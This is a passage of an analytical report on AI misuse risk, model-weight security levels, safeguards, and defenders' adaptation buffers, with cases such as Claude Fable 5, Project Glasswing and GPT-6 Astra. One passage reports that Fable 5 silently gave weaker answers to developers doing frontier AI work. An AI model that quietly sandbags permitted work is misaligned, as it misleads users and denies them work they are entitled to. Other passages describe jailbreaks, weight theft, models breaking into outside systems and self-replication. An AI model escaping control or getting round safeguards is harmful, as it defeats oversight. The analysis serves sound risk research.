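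Let *f* be the share of would-be attackers who get the model's full help, and *u* the uplift, which is 10 here. The model then adds 0.01 × *f* × (*u* − 1) attacks a year. If society accepts an extra 0.05 attacks a year, as before, the largest acceptable uplift is

*u* = 1 + 5/*f*.

| Share who get the model's help | Expected attacks per year with tenfold uplift | Largest acceptable uplift |
|---|---|---|
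| 100% | 0.1 | 6 times |
| 5% | 0.0145 | 101 times |
| 1% | 0.0109 | 501 times |

The tenfold model exceeds the limit if access is open, but if access is restricted to 5 percent, a model could give ten times the uplift of the tenfold model and still be within the limit.

The calculation assumes that the 5 percent are typical, but people who get around a filter are probably more skilled and determined than the rest. If those 50 each had a 1 in 10,000 chance even without the model, a tenfold uplift would add 0.045 attacks a year, which is only just acceptable. The calculation also assumes that only the developer runs the model.

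### How capability gets away from its developer

Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing requests. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) compares the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4 with an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words) to run such a model. A thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but that is harder to keep secret than the weights.

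The effect of a theft on *f* depends on who steals the model. A government may keep the model to itself, which gives one very capable attacker its full help but gives amateurs no new help. A criminal who posts the weights online gives that help to everyone with suitable hardware. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Because a leak is permanent, even a modest yearly risk adds up, and a 10 percent chance each year becomes a 41 percent chance over five years.

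A developer that releases its weights openly puts *f* at or near 100 percent from the first day. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so guarding a closed model holds the risk down only until people can download a comparable one.

A competitor can copy much of a model's ability without stealing its weights. In distillation, it sends the model many questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. The original developer's filters don't apply to the copy. If the original refuses to discuss viruses, the copy won't learn about viruses from it. But the copy may still learn general skills, such as planning and programming, from harmless answers, and its owner can then train it on the subjects the original refused to discuss. Most of the experts RAND consulted agreed that the feasibility of such attacks was very uncertain. Developers can limit questions per account,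 but an attacker can open many accounts.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and defined five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers attacking at random | Multifactor authentication; records of who accesses sensitive data |
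| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to the weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | State-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
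| SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network, except for weights in production use; eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. It warns that strong defenses against one kind of attack don't make up for weak defenses against another.

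One of these measures limits how fast data can leave the hardware that holds the weights. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while the text it produces is tiny by comparison. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and only 1 gigabyte can leave each hour, a thief would need about 83 days to copy them over the network, which gives the security team time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and almost free of side effects, while others thought it would fail to stop theft and would seriously hamper legitimate use.

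They disagreed even more about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and expected that developers would need new kinds of hardware, and probably help from national security agencies, to reach it.

Developers don't publicly state which level they meet, according to *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI. The speaker said weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, though this would probably become rarer. A company that allows weights on laptops doesn't meet even SL2. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic describes the thieves it worries about, including states, company insiders, people who might get hired under a false identity, and employees whom outsiders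 pressure to share data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A developer would need at least SL4 to stop all of these.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls for reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, starting with the buildings, hardware and staff that companies have to plan years ahead. If that timetable is realistic, developers will have to protect the models of 2026 and 2027 with weaker security. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach SL5, partly because AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. Measures that meet SL3 one year could therefore fall short of it the next.

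Even perfect security for the weights would not protect the methods used to train them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a competitor can learn some of these methods from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. The competitor would still need the computing power to train its own model.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, passes certain requests about cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for Mythos 5 and at first offered it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers through the Project Glasswing programme. A test of the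 underlying model's abilities would give the same result for both, although releasing them carries very different risks.

Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Silicon Canals reports that Fable 5 couldn't explain what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes disease) without handing over to the weaker model. To address this, Anthropic gives approved biologists access to Mythos 5 through a separate programme. This eases the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, because a vetted researcher gets answers that a filter would withhold. But the limit then depends on the vetting, and the disgruntled scientist with a well-equipped laboratory might well pass it.

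A safeguard against distillation caused more trouble. According to aicentral's *Grounded*, Fable 5 deliberately gave weaker answers, without telling the user, when it detected work on developing frontier language models, including attempts to distil its abilities into smaller models. Developers who had nothing to do with distillation were furious. Anthropic apologised within two days and promised to tell users whenever this happened, but kept the restriction.

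On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using both models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Before the launch, testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. Anthropic suspected that no developer could yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

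A narrow jailbreak raises *f* only for a few tasks, and it adds almost no uplift if other models can already do them. A universal jailbreak that spread online could raise *f* from 5 percent to nearly 100 percent within days. Anthropic could respond to that by taking its models offline because it kept the weights on its own servers, whereas a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model. According to aicentral, the order arrived at 5:21 pm, and both models were offline by 9:59 pm.

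Webteractive (2026) reports that in late June the government first restored access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for more than 100 American institutions. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after the government had lifted the controls, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). For those few days, the government seems to have trusted limits on who could use the model more than it trusted the filters.

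Neither method reduces *f* to zero. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* mentions a September report by Anthropic on people who used Claude for weapons development, cyber operations, surveillance and fraud. Safeguards also cost money. Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying the classifiers that block help with biological weapons account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models.

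### What Anthropic delayed in November 2026

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on what developers do, including the safeguards they build and their willingness to hold a model back. The essay, published on 30 November, announced several delays, which some reports confused with one another. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week pause in releasing a model, but the six weeks apply to training. The passage Johnson quotes from the essay describes two other delays.

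- Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main reasons were to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.
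- It limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Anthropic's earlier stock market filing, from October, supports the account of the training delay. It disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect the weights from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). A company takes a legal risk if it makes a false statement in such a filing. But as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The blog also notes that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, so the pause in releases can't have covered every recent model.

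The training delay makes sense as a security measure because there are no weights to steal until training begins. Anthropic is using the time to set up computing systems that protect weights better, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The access calculation also gives a reason to pause releases. If a new model's uplift were 201 times instead of 101, safeguards would have to stop 97.5 percent of would-be attackers rather than 95 percent to keep it within the limit, so a classifier that was good enough for the previous model might not be good enough for the new one.

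### Dangers that security does and doesn't reduce

Security and restricted access raise the limit most for misuse, because they reduce the number of dangerous people who get help from the model. Good security also protects the takeover limit, because a model that escapes or is stolen is no longer subject to the countermeasures that kept it from being able to take over. The isolated storage and data limits that hinder a thief also hinder a model that tries to copy its weights to another computer.

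A model can act outside its developer's computers even if its weights never leave them. In the test incidents of 2026, Claude broke into other organisations' systems over an ordinary network connection. In the replication experiment by Air and colleagues, models that couldn't reach their own weights installed a freely available model instead. A developer therefore has to restrict what its model can connect to, as well as who can copy it.

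Securing the weights does little to prevent accidents among permitted users. An agent that pays the wrong invoice for one customer in a thousand will do so however well its developer guards the weights. Restricting access to a twentieth of the customers would cut total losses to about a twentieth, but it would cut the benefits by about as much.

Security also does little to stop people who already control the model, such as a chief executive planning to seize power. Strong security could even help such a plan by ensuring that nobody else has an equally capable model.

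A model that is dangerous inside its own company is a similar problem, because it already has the access it needs. Anthropic's limit on its own staff's use addresses this more directly than secure storage does. So does another step that Lotz describes. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, but Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what counts. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

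### Secrecy and concentrated power

Many people object to tight security because it gives very few people control of the most powerful systems. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who says that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would have the power to switch it off. Le Pogam also thinks that rules only the largest companies can afford to follow would let them shut out competitors. The suspension of Fable 5 partly supports his worry about officials, since the government cut off every user with a letter that gave no specific details of its concern.

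The companies may have few internal checks. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock market filing, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely. Together with the employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to help govern the company. Security can also weaken informal checks. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which would leave fewer people able to notice misuse of the model or refuse to take part in it.

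One reply is that outsiders can examine a model without having a copy of it, by questioning it through the same copy-resistant software that employees use. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access". However, thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies haven't fully kept their promise of such access, because they also want to protect their trade secrets.

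Some security measures also spread control instead of concentrating it. At SL3, sensitive operations on the weights need approval from several people, which hinders an executive acting alone as well as a thief. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers describe their security publicly in general terms and share the details with a government agency on request. The agency could then check a developer's claims, though this would do little to reassure people who fear the government more than the developer.

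The objection is therefore stronger against secrecy about a model's risks than against secrecy about its weights. A developer can publish its test results, incidents and security level without helping a thief much. But even if it published all of these in full, a few people would still control a system that nobody else has.

### Evidence that a security level is enough

RAND's security levels describe which attackers a developer can stop, but which attackers it needs to stop depends on the model. SL3 may be enough for a model that helps only novices, if no government would bother to steal it, but not for one that could help a state build new weapons.

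The absence of any known theft is weak evidence that security works. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, and many national security experts said that the public never hears about the vast majority of attacks by the best-resourced states. A developer can learn more by having people try to steal the weights as a test. At SL3, RAND recommends hiring an elite outside team, funding it well, showing it the system's design and code, and having it act as an insider. At SL4, the developer should also run automated and manual attempts to extract the weights.

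Such tests need many attempts to rule out a small risk. If 20 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that upper bound to 1 percent takes about 300 failures in a row. Even then, the result applies only to attackers about as good as the testers, and a leading state may know of flaws that no tester has found.

For restricted access, the most useful figure to measure would be *f*. Researchers could repeat the laboratory trial with three groups: one with only the internet, one with the public version of the model, and one with the model without its safeguards. They would have to encourage the second group to get around the safeguards and give it time to try. If that group did no better than the internet group while the third did much better, the safeguards would be working. The trial would need far more people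 than the original, which was too small to detect even a large uplift reliably.

A developer could test for leaks through distillation by training a small model on answers available to ordinary customers, then measuring how much dangerous ability the small model gains. The developer would have to repeat the test for each new model, because a small model can learn more from a more capable one.

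## Whether defences and governments can adapt in time

Guarding a model reduces the risk only until people can download an equally capable one. In the earlier example, the expected number of attacks would then rise from 0.0145 a year to 0.1.

Better defences can lower the attack rate again. If a defence cuts every attacker's chance of success to a tenth, the rate with AI's help returns to 0.01 attacks a year, where it was before the model existed. The defence also raises the misuse limit. If society still accepts 0.06 attacks a year in total, a model open to anyone could give an uplift of 60 times instead of 6.

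Researchers disagree about whether governments should try to keep such abilities from most people indefinitely or accept that they will spread and use the time before then to build defences.

### The case for lasting restriction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) favours restricting AI abilities that terrorists could use to cause a catastrophe. It models these restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons controls. Governments would track high-end AI chips and stop smuggling, developers would protect their model weights from theft, and AI companies would detect and block malicious use.

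Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it helps attackers more and the harm could be catastrophic. They think AI helps attackers more in two important cases, engineered diseases and attacks on critical infrastructure. A pathogen copies itself and spreads while scientists are still looking for a treatment. A power company may be unable to update its software because the equipment has to run without interruption or the firm that wrote the software has gone out of business, and an attacker needs to find only one flaw that the company missed. They grant that software with frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, is much more resilient.

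### Toner's case for adaptation

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that the world isn't ready. She rejects lasting restriction because matching any given level of performance gets cheaper over time, even though training the best model of the day gets more expensive. She therefore distinguishes "frontier targets", which concern the most advanced systems at any given time, from "fixed-capability targets", which concern a particular ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox.

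Suppose training a model with that ability first costs $100 million, and the cost falls by two-thirds every year (the figures are invented). It would cost about $1.2 million after four years and about $140,000 after six. Toner compares this to a world in which making a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium, until the traces in the soil bring anyone with a large enough plot of land under scrutiny.

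Restrictions aimed at the frontier don't erode in this way, because frontier systems keep getting more expensive. Export controls can reduce the number of organisations able to build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, even though they can't stop someone from putting eight in a basement.

For fixed capabilities, Toner proposes making the most of the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She suggests that developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases of models with a dangerous capability, and that researchers can lengthen it by getting better at forecasting such capabilities, so that preparation starts sooner. She supports some restriction, as long as it is temporary and people use the time to prepare.

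Toner doesn't claim that this will be enough. She is pessimistic about the world's chances if AI progresses so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave no time to adapt. She doesn't extend the argument to AI takeover. Societies have long adapted to criminals using new tools, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves.

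The two camps may be closer than they appear. Toner finds that, when pressed, many people who call for nonproliferation want only to delay open releases by a year or two, and that they worry at least as much about takeover as about misuse. She thinks Hendrycks and his co-authors do mean indefinite restriction, though.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on the cost of restriction

In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that lasting restriction would require a government to control downloadable models, then access to hosted ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They would rather invest in resilience, and they ask supporters of restriction where they would stop.

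They also think restriction is fragile because it relies on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that made training much cheaper could end the protection for everyone at once, and the damage would be greater if nobody had built other defences by then.

Their main precedent is encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The comparison supports their case better for software than for biology, because encryption mostly protects its users, while instructions for making a virus protect nobody directly.

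People have also adapted to a dangerous technology before. AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives the example of road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 thanks to measures such as seatbelts and drink-driving laws, even though the number of cars kept growing. But cars had been common for decades by then, and nobody expects the adaptation buffer for an AI capability to last that long.

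### How long the buffer lasts

The usual measure of the buffer is how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September 2026 report in which Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, estimated the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent general figure, based on the number of days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, the model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

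The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on an index of cyber ability from the research organisation Epoch AI. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate has a wider range and has fallen.

| Measured by | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | About 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
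| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

None of these figures covers biology, where the misuse limit depends on different skills.

The lag can understate how long an ability takes to reach ordinary attackers. Mozilla compared models running on hosted services, and the best open models need far more hardware than most people have. The weights of Kimi K3, one of these models, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists at least 64 specialised chips in its set-up for running it. On the general index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. An attacker could rent a hosted model instead, though the company running it might notice what they were doing. A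 criminal gang or a small state could buy the hardware.

A developer can also shorten defenders' head start by releasing its own model. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for the general release of models at the level of Claude Mythos, and that it knew of no other developer that had. The same month, it released Fable 5 to the public. From then on, defenders' head start depended on how well the model's filters worked.

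### How long defences take

A software flaw stays dangerous until someone finds it, the program's maintainers fix it, and every user installs the fix. According to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, maintainers take about two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw. Installation takes much longer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* gives a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to have used and 107 days for others, based on data from February 2026.

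Two weeks plus 107 days is about four months, which is roughly as long as the general lag and shorter than most estimates of the cyber lag. So if defenders find a flaw as soon as a frontier model makes that possible, they can fix about half the affected systems before a comparable open model is released. The other half will still be vulnerable to anyone who downloads that model.

Publishing a fix also helps attackers find the flaw, and they act much faster than a typical company. Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports that the security firm Rapid7 found an average of three days between the disclosure of a high-severity flaw and its first use in an attack. That average covers only flaws that attackers used, 43 of them in the third quarter of 2026, so most flaws don't lead to attacks this quickly.

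A recent flaw in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, shows that much of the delay in protecting servers can come after developers publish a fix. A researcher at Anthropic reported the flaw, and Claude wrote a working attack that takes complete control of some servers over the network. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the fix took four lines of code and that the main Linux developers published it in mid-October. On 31 October, Ubuntu and Red Hat, which distribute Linux to many companies, were still preparing the fix for their own versions. One researcher counted about 2.1 million servers that attackers could reach through the affected feature, and had already seen somebody scanning for them. Nobody had yet reported large-scale attacks. Red Hat had published firewall rules that block the attack, so administrators could protect their servers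 without waiting for the update.

Flaws now take less work to find than to fix. Hackaday describes a ten-day scan of Linux in which an unreleased OpenAI model produced 948 working attacks, at about $1,300 each. All of them require the attacker to already have some access to the machine. In the same ten days, other contributors fixed just over 100 flaws of this kind.

Public bodies are among the slowest to fix security flaws. The security firm Detectify examined 1,293 of its customers and found that those in the public sector resolved 8.3 percent of serious flaws within 90 days, compared with 37.4 percent for technology companies (Help Net Security, *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, 2026). Some of the remaining flaws may be in unimportant systems, and Detectify's customers may not be typical. Still, hospitals and town councils may well need a buffer measured in years.

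Some biological defences take longer to prepare than others. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences as soon as they have the software and a reason to use it, but a few suppliers that refuse could undo much of the benefit. Governments can stockpile masks and other protective equipment years ahead, without knowing which disease is coming. Scientists can't make a vaccine for a new virus until they have the virus. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was exceptionally fast but still longer than any of the lags in the table. Toner therefore also suggests work on broad-spectrum antivirals and a universal flu vaccine, which could begin before anyone knows what the threat is.

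Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens. If open-weight models are now three to seven months behind in biology too, people can already download models equivalent to those she had in mind. The laboratory trial with novices suggests that those models helped less in practice than developers had feared. The end of this first buffer may therefore not have been very dangerous, but the end of a later one could be more so.

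### What a delay is worth

In the example, the model adds 0.09 attacks a year with open access and no new defence. The table shows how restriction and defence together affect the total added over ten years. It leaves out the much smaller risk while access is restricted.

| Anyone can download the model after | The defence works after | Extra attacks expected in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Never | 0.87 |
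| 24 months | Never | 0.72 |
| 4 months | 18 months | 0.11 |
| 24 months | 18 months | 0 |

A restriction that adds 20 months of delay but leads to no new defence prevents only about a sixth of the extra attacks, while a defence that arrives 14 months late prevents nearly nine-tenths of them. This supports Toner's view that delay is valuable mainly for what people build during it.

Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that the defence in the table is unrealistically good. If attackers have a lasting advantage, the best available defence might only halve their chances. With a lag of four months, the ten-year total would then be about 0.45 instead of 0.11. Even 0.11 may be unacceptable if a single attack could start a pandemic. But if no good defence exists, restriction has to last indefinitely, which gets harder as costs fall. The misuse limit would eventually fall to the level of ability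 that the world can withstand everyone having.

A defence also becomes less effective as models improve. If the uplift from open-weight models doubled every six months, it would offset a tenfold improvement in defence in about 20 months. Defences and governments therefore have to keep adapting for as long as models keep getting more capable.

### Project Glasswing as a test

Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to use an adaptation buffer deliberately. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so it kept the model from the public and gave it to defenders first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain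 critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model. In June, it added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to CyberScoop. SecurityBrief reports that they included suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

The model soon found flaws that people had missed for decades. One in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. Maintainers have fixed both.

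The totals are harder to interpret because Anthropic publishes two separate counts. One covers the partners' own systems, where CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The count comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. The report does not give the number of these flaws that partners have fixed, which matters most for adaptation.

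The other count does include fixes. It covers Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. The May figure comes from Anthropic's dashboard, as quoted on Openwall (2026), and the later figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Known fixes |
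|---|---|---|
| May | 23,019 | 97 |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 |

Patrick Garrity, who wrote the VulnCheck analysis, calls this a "staggering failure", but his comparison of 217 fixes with 37,966 findings is too harsh. The larger number includes every possible flaw that Claude suggested, before anyone had checked it, according to the glossary Anthropic (2026) publishes with the figures. It is fairer to compare the fixes with the flaws that Anthropic has reported to maintainers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a breakdown that implies about 5,080 such reports, excluding duplicates and withdrawn ones, of which maintainers have fixed about 4 percent. The ledger may also miss some fixes, since Garrity found 442 officially catalogued flaws that he could attribute to Anthropic, about twice the number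 of fixes in the ledger.

Four percent is still very low after seven months. In June, the security expert Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Both had a good explanation at the time, since researchers by convention keep a flaw secret for 90 days, as Anthropic notes, so that users have time to update. By November, the earliest reports were far past 90 days old, although many others were more recent. Only 15 new fixes appeared in the eight weeks before 2 November.

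The main obstacle is a shortage of people to check and repair code. In October, Anthropic said it had manually reviewed about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidate flaws. It has since sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, and released a tool that lets maintainers scan their own code and sort the results. Critics say this shifts the work of checking to the volunteers the project promised to help. Some of those volunteers had already asked Anthropic to slow down in the spring.

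Unchecked reports can waste a lot of that time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and had examined 34 of them by early November. He rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and was still undecided on nine. Anthropic reports that 94.2 percent of its findings reviewed by outside security firms are real, though it counts duplicates as real. Stenberg's results cover only one program, but they are a reason not to assume the same rate for unreviewed findings.

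Garrity also argues that the danger was overstated, because attackers have used only two of the 442 flaws. The flaws may be of little use to criminals, or defenders may have fixed them in time, which was the purpose of the project. The figures can't show which explanation is right while the strongest models remain restricted.

That period may be ending. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). By that estimate, the best open-weight model had matched the best closed models of late March to late April, around when Glasswing began. A similar score on an index doesn't prove that an open model can match Mythos Preview's best attacks. But if it can, the buffer lasted about half a year, and most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported were still unfixed when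 it ended.

### What governments need in order to respond

Volunteers and companies can repair their own software, but only governments can run a national emergency response or require hospitals to prepare for an emergency. To do so, a government needs to detect attacks, have the legal power to act, employ people with the right skills, and coordinate the organisations involved.

AI's use in an attack is hard to detect because the attack may look like any other. Rapid7 found that only 8 percent of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter of 2026 mentioned AI as part of an operation, and its vice president of intelligence concludes that a surge in AI-driven attacks "hasn't materialized". This is evidence against the most alarming accounts, though the figure would also be low if investigators couldn't recognise AI's involvement. Organisations can also miss a break-in entirely, as the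 first two that Claude accidentally broke into did.

Governments often have more legal power over AI companies than over the systems that need protection. The US government's order in June took Fable 5 offline within hours, but a government team that discovers a flaw may have no authority over the system that contains it. Detectify's chief executive, Rickard Carlsson, says the system may belong to another department, depend on an old supplier, or support a service that can't safely be switched off.

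Carlsson also blames a shortage of specialists. In the ten countries that reported the most ransomware incidents in the third quarter, attacks on governments rose from 48 to 55, including an increase from 16 to 25 in the United States. These figures don't show how many attackers used AI, but more attacks leave the same staff less time to prepare for new threats.

More staff won't help much if the delay is elsewhere. Suppose a government takes 10 days to detect an attack, 5 to establish its legal authority, 15 to produce a fix and 60 to get every agency to install it. Doubling the number of engineers who write the fix might save a week, while giving one office the power to make agencies install it within 10 days would save 50 days.

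Kapoor and Narayanan think the United States is particularly bad at building resilience, which requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and somebody to build early-warning systems and pass information to schools and hospitals. They argue that vetoes and procedures accumulated over decades have badly weakened the government's ability to do this. As a result, a single executive order against AI companies looks attractive even when it is less effective. Their only example of recent progress on coordination is a letter from members of Congress asking for more coordination. The essay has no figures on staff or budgets, so it supports the claim that American public capacity is weak better than the claim that it is still shrinking.

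Weak government undermines the case for resilience as well as the case for restriction. If the government can't carry out resilience measures, the 18 months in the example could become many years, and a longer restriction would be worth more. But a weak government would probably also struggle to track chips and small developers around the world.

Governments can at least issue joint warnings. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that in early December 2026, the White House's cyber office, the National Security Agency and the country's civilian cybersecurity agency published a joint statement on recent advances in breaking encryption. Eight companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, joined them in urging a rapid move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The details, including any part AI played, were still unclear when he wrote. Issuing a warning is quicker than acting on it,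 because every organisation that uses the older encryption has to replace it.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The spread of models as capable as Mythos Preview will test whether software defences have adapted in time. On the day such a model becomes free to download, researchers could record how many of the flaws found through Glasswing remain unfixed, then count attacks on them over the following months. Anthropic already publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each flaw it finds in open-source software before it reveals the details, so outsiders can later check what it knew and when. For this test, Anthropic would also have to persuade its partners to publish how many of their 129,000 flaws they have fixed.

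If attacks didn't increase, that would mean adaptation had kept up. If they increased mainly at organisations that had not installed available fixes, the best response would be faster installation, with short restrictions to allow time for it. If they also increased at organisations with well-maintained systems, that would support Hendrycks and his co-authors, because attackers would have kept their advantage even against defenders who do everything right.

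The same test can't be run in biology, because it would mean waiting for attacks, but governments can test individual defences. They could send disguised orders for dangerous sequences to DNA suppliers, time how long protective equipment takes to reach hospitals, and rehearse producing a vaccine for an unfamiliar virus. Researchers would also have to measure the open-weight lag in biology, using models that run on hardware a small group could afford. If the lag were six months and the defences took five years, supporters of restriction would need to show how it could cover the remaining four and a half years as costs fall.

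## One model judged by each notion: GPT-6 Astra

Whether the world's defences are ready matters most when a developer decides whether to release a model. OpenAI decided to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Outside groups had also tested the model, so there is enough evidence to compare it with the upper edge under each notion of danger.

Astra is above the lower edge for a lot of valuable work. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that it scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The best score in July 2025 was about 5 percent, on an earlier version of the set. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra also solved about 78 percent of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix.

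### Misuse with and without safeguards

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classifies Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cyber. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of a widely used browser that lacked some of the normal protections. It needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. In a separate test, it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

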